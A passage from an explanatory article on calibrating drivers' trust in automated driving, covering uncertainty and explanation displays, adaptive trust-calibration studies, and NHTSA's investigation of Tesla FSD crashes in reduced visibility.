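|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 | 69 | 65 |
| Reassuring animation | 80 | 75 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Uncertainty symbol | 80 | 35 | 75.5 | 57.5 |

The uncertainty symbol brings drivers' trust closest to the car's capability in low sun and does as well as any other display on a clear road. Whether it raises or lowers average trust compared with no display depends only on how much of the driving is difficult. The animation raises trust everywhere, and most where the car is weakest, so a carmaker that measured only average trust would choose it both times.

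In Helldin's study, the people who saw the uncertainty display also spent more time looking away from the road. That is a benefit if the car is responsible for watching, since they could do something else and still take over in time. But a Level 2 driver has to supervise the car, and could take a display of high confidence as permission to read a message.

Another option is for the car to explain its actions. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Why did my car just do that?*, using a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself and announced it in advance. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Hearing only what the car was doing led to poor driving. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so a company that chose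 messages by customer satisfaction would not choose the safest one.

Messages like these accompany and explain the car's actions, so the driver hears none when the Mach-E fails to slow for a stopped vehicle.

### An adaptive system, step by step

Drivers soon stop noticing a display that is always on. Some researchers therefore want the system to estimate the user's trust and alert the user only when that trust seems too high or too low. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) presents such a method for hands-off city driving. Its model estimates a driver's trust and workload from where the driver looks and whether the driver relies on the automation, then varies how much information to show. It includes workload because too much information can overwhelm a driver who is already busy.

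In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a simpler system on an online drone simulator, so the results may not carry over to cars. Participants flew a drone along a road and stopped at up to 30 checkpoints to look for potholes. At each one they could inspect a picture themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75 percent of the time.

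1. The signal is the participant's choice between automatic and manual inspection.
2. The program estimates trust from that choice. Somebody who picks the drone presumably thinks it will do better than they would.
3. It then decides whether the choice is a mistake. It flags any automatic inspection at a checkpoint where the person is actually better than the drone. If the program has also flagged at least one of the previous two checkpoints, it concludes that the person over-trusts the drone.
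4. The message is a brief cue. Depending on the group, participants saw a red warning triangle, heard a falling tone, read "This choice might not be a good idea", or saw a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state.

In an invented run, the weather turns bad just before checkpoint 10:

| Checkpoint | Drone's reliability | Choice | Flagged | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | Drone | No | No |
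| 10 | 50% | Drone | Yes | No |
| 11 | 50% | Drone | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 50% | Manual | No | No |
| 13 | 50% | Drone | Yes | Yes |

Among the 116 participants analyzed, those who got no cue kept relying on the drone in bad weather, even though an on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability the whole time. Cues significantly changed what people chose. One of the groups that got them also became significantly better than the no-cue group at telling damaged road from sound road.

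The no-cue group had the right information in front of them but did not act on it, so an accurate gauge on the dashboard may not be enough.

The method would be hard to use in a car. The program reacts only to a second bad choice within three checkpoints, and a driver may not survive the first. It also compares the drone's performance with the user's and never measures trust directly. A person who believes that a drone that is 90 percent reliable is never wrong over-trusts it, but gets no cue because the drone is still the better inspector.

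The most serious difficulty is that the program needs a figure for how reliable the automation is at that moment. Okamura and Yamada could supply one because they had set the reliability themselves. A car has to estimate it from its own sensors, which may themselves be faulty.

### When a car misses its own poor vision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies only on cameras to see the road, and sun glare, fog or dust can blind them. Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver, and NHTSA is investigating whether it does. The agency began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

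NHTSA has counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of the same kind. When NHTSA closed the preliminary phase, it noted that the car in each of these further crashes had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

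Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also said that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have caused it to undercount crashes.

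A warning system that usually works can lead to more crashes than no system at all if drivers learn to wait for its alerts. Suppose that, across a large fleet, low sun blinds a car's cameras to a vehicle ahead 20 times. With no warning system, drivers watch closely and catch 18 of the 20, so two end in a crash. With a system that gives good warning of 12, drivers handle all of those but must catch the other eight without an alert. If they catch at least six of the eight, there are no more crashes than before. If they have learned to wait for the alert and catch only four, there are four crashes instead of two.

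That is why NHTSA's questions go beyond the software. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), a letter to Tesla, the agency writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking out of the side window could easily miss a silent yellow message, though there could be a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound needlessly.

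The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. When somebody posted a video saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk answered, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another reply, Tesla wrote that the system can drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believed these posts would have no reason to be more careful in fog, and might not question the lack of an alert. Regulators can make a company rename a product, as California did, without changing messages like these.

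Further down, NHTSA asks Tesla to assess how well consumers' expectations of the system in poor visibility match what it can do, and to provide any research on the subject. This is close to a request for calibration data, which outsiders have never had for these cars. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026 but do not appear to be public. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way. The investigation does not seem to have led to a recall since.
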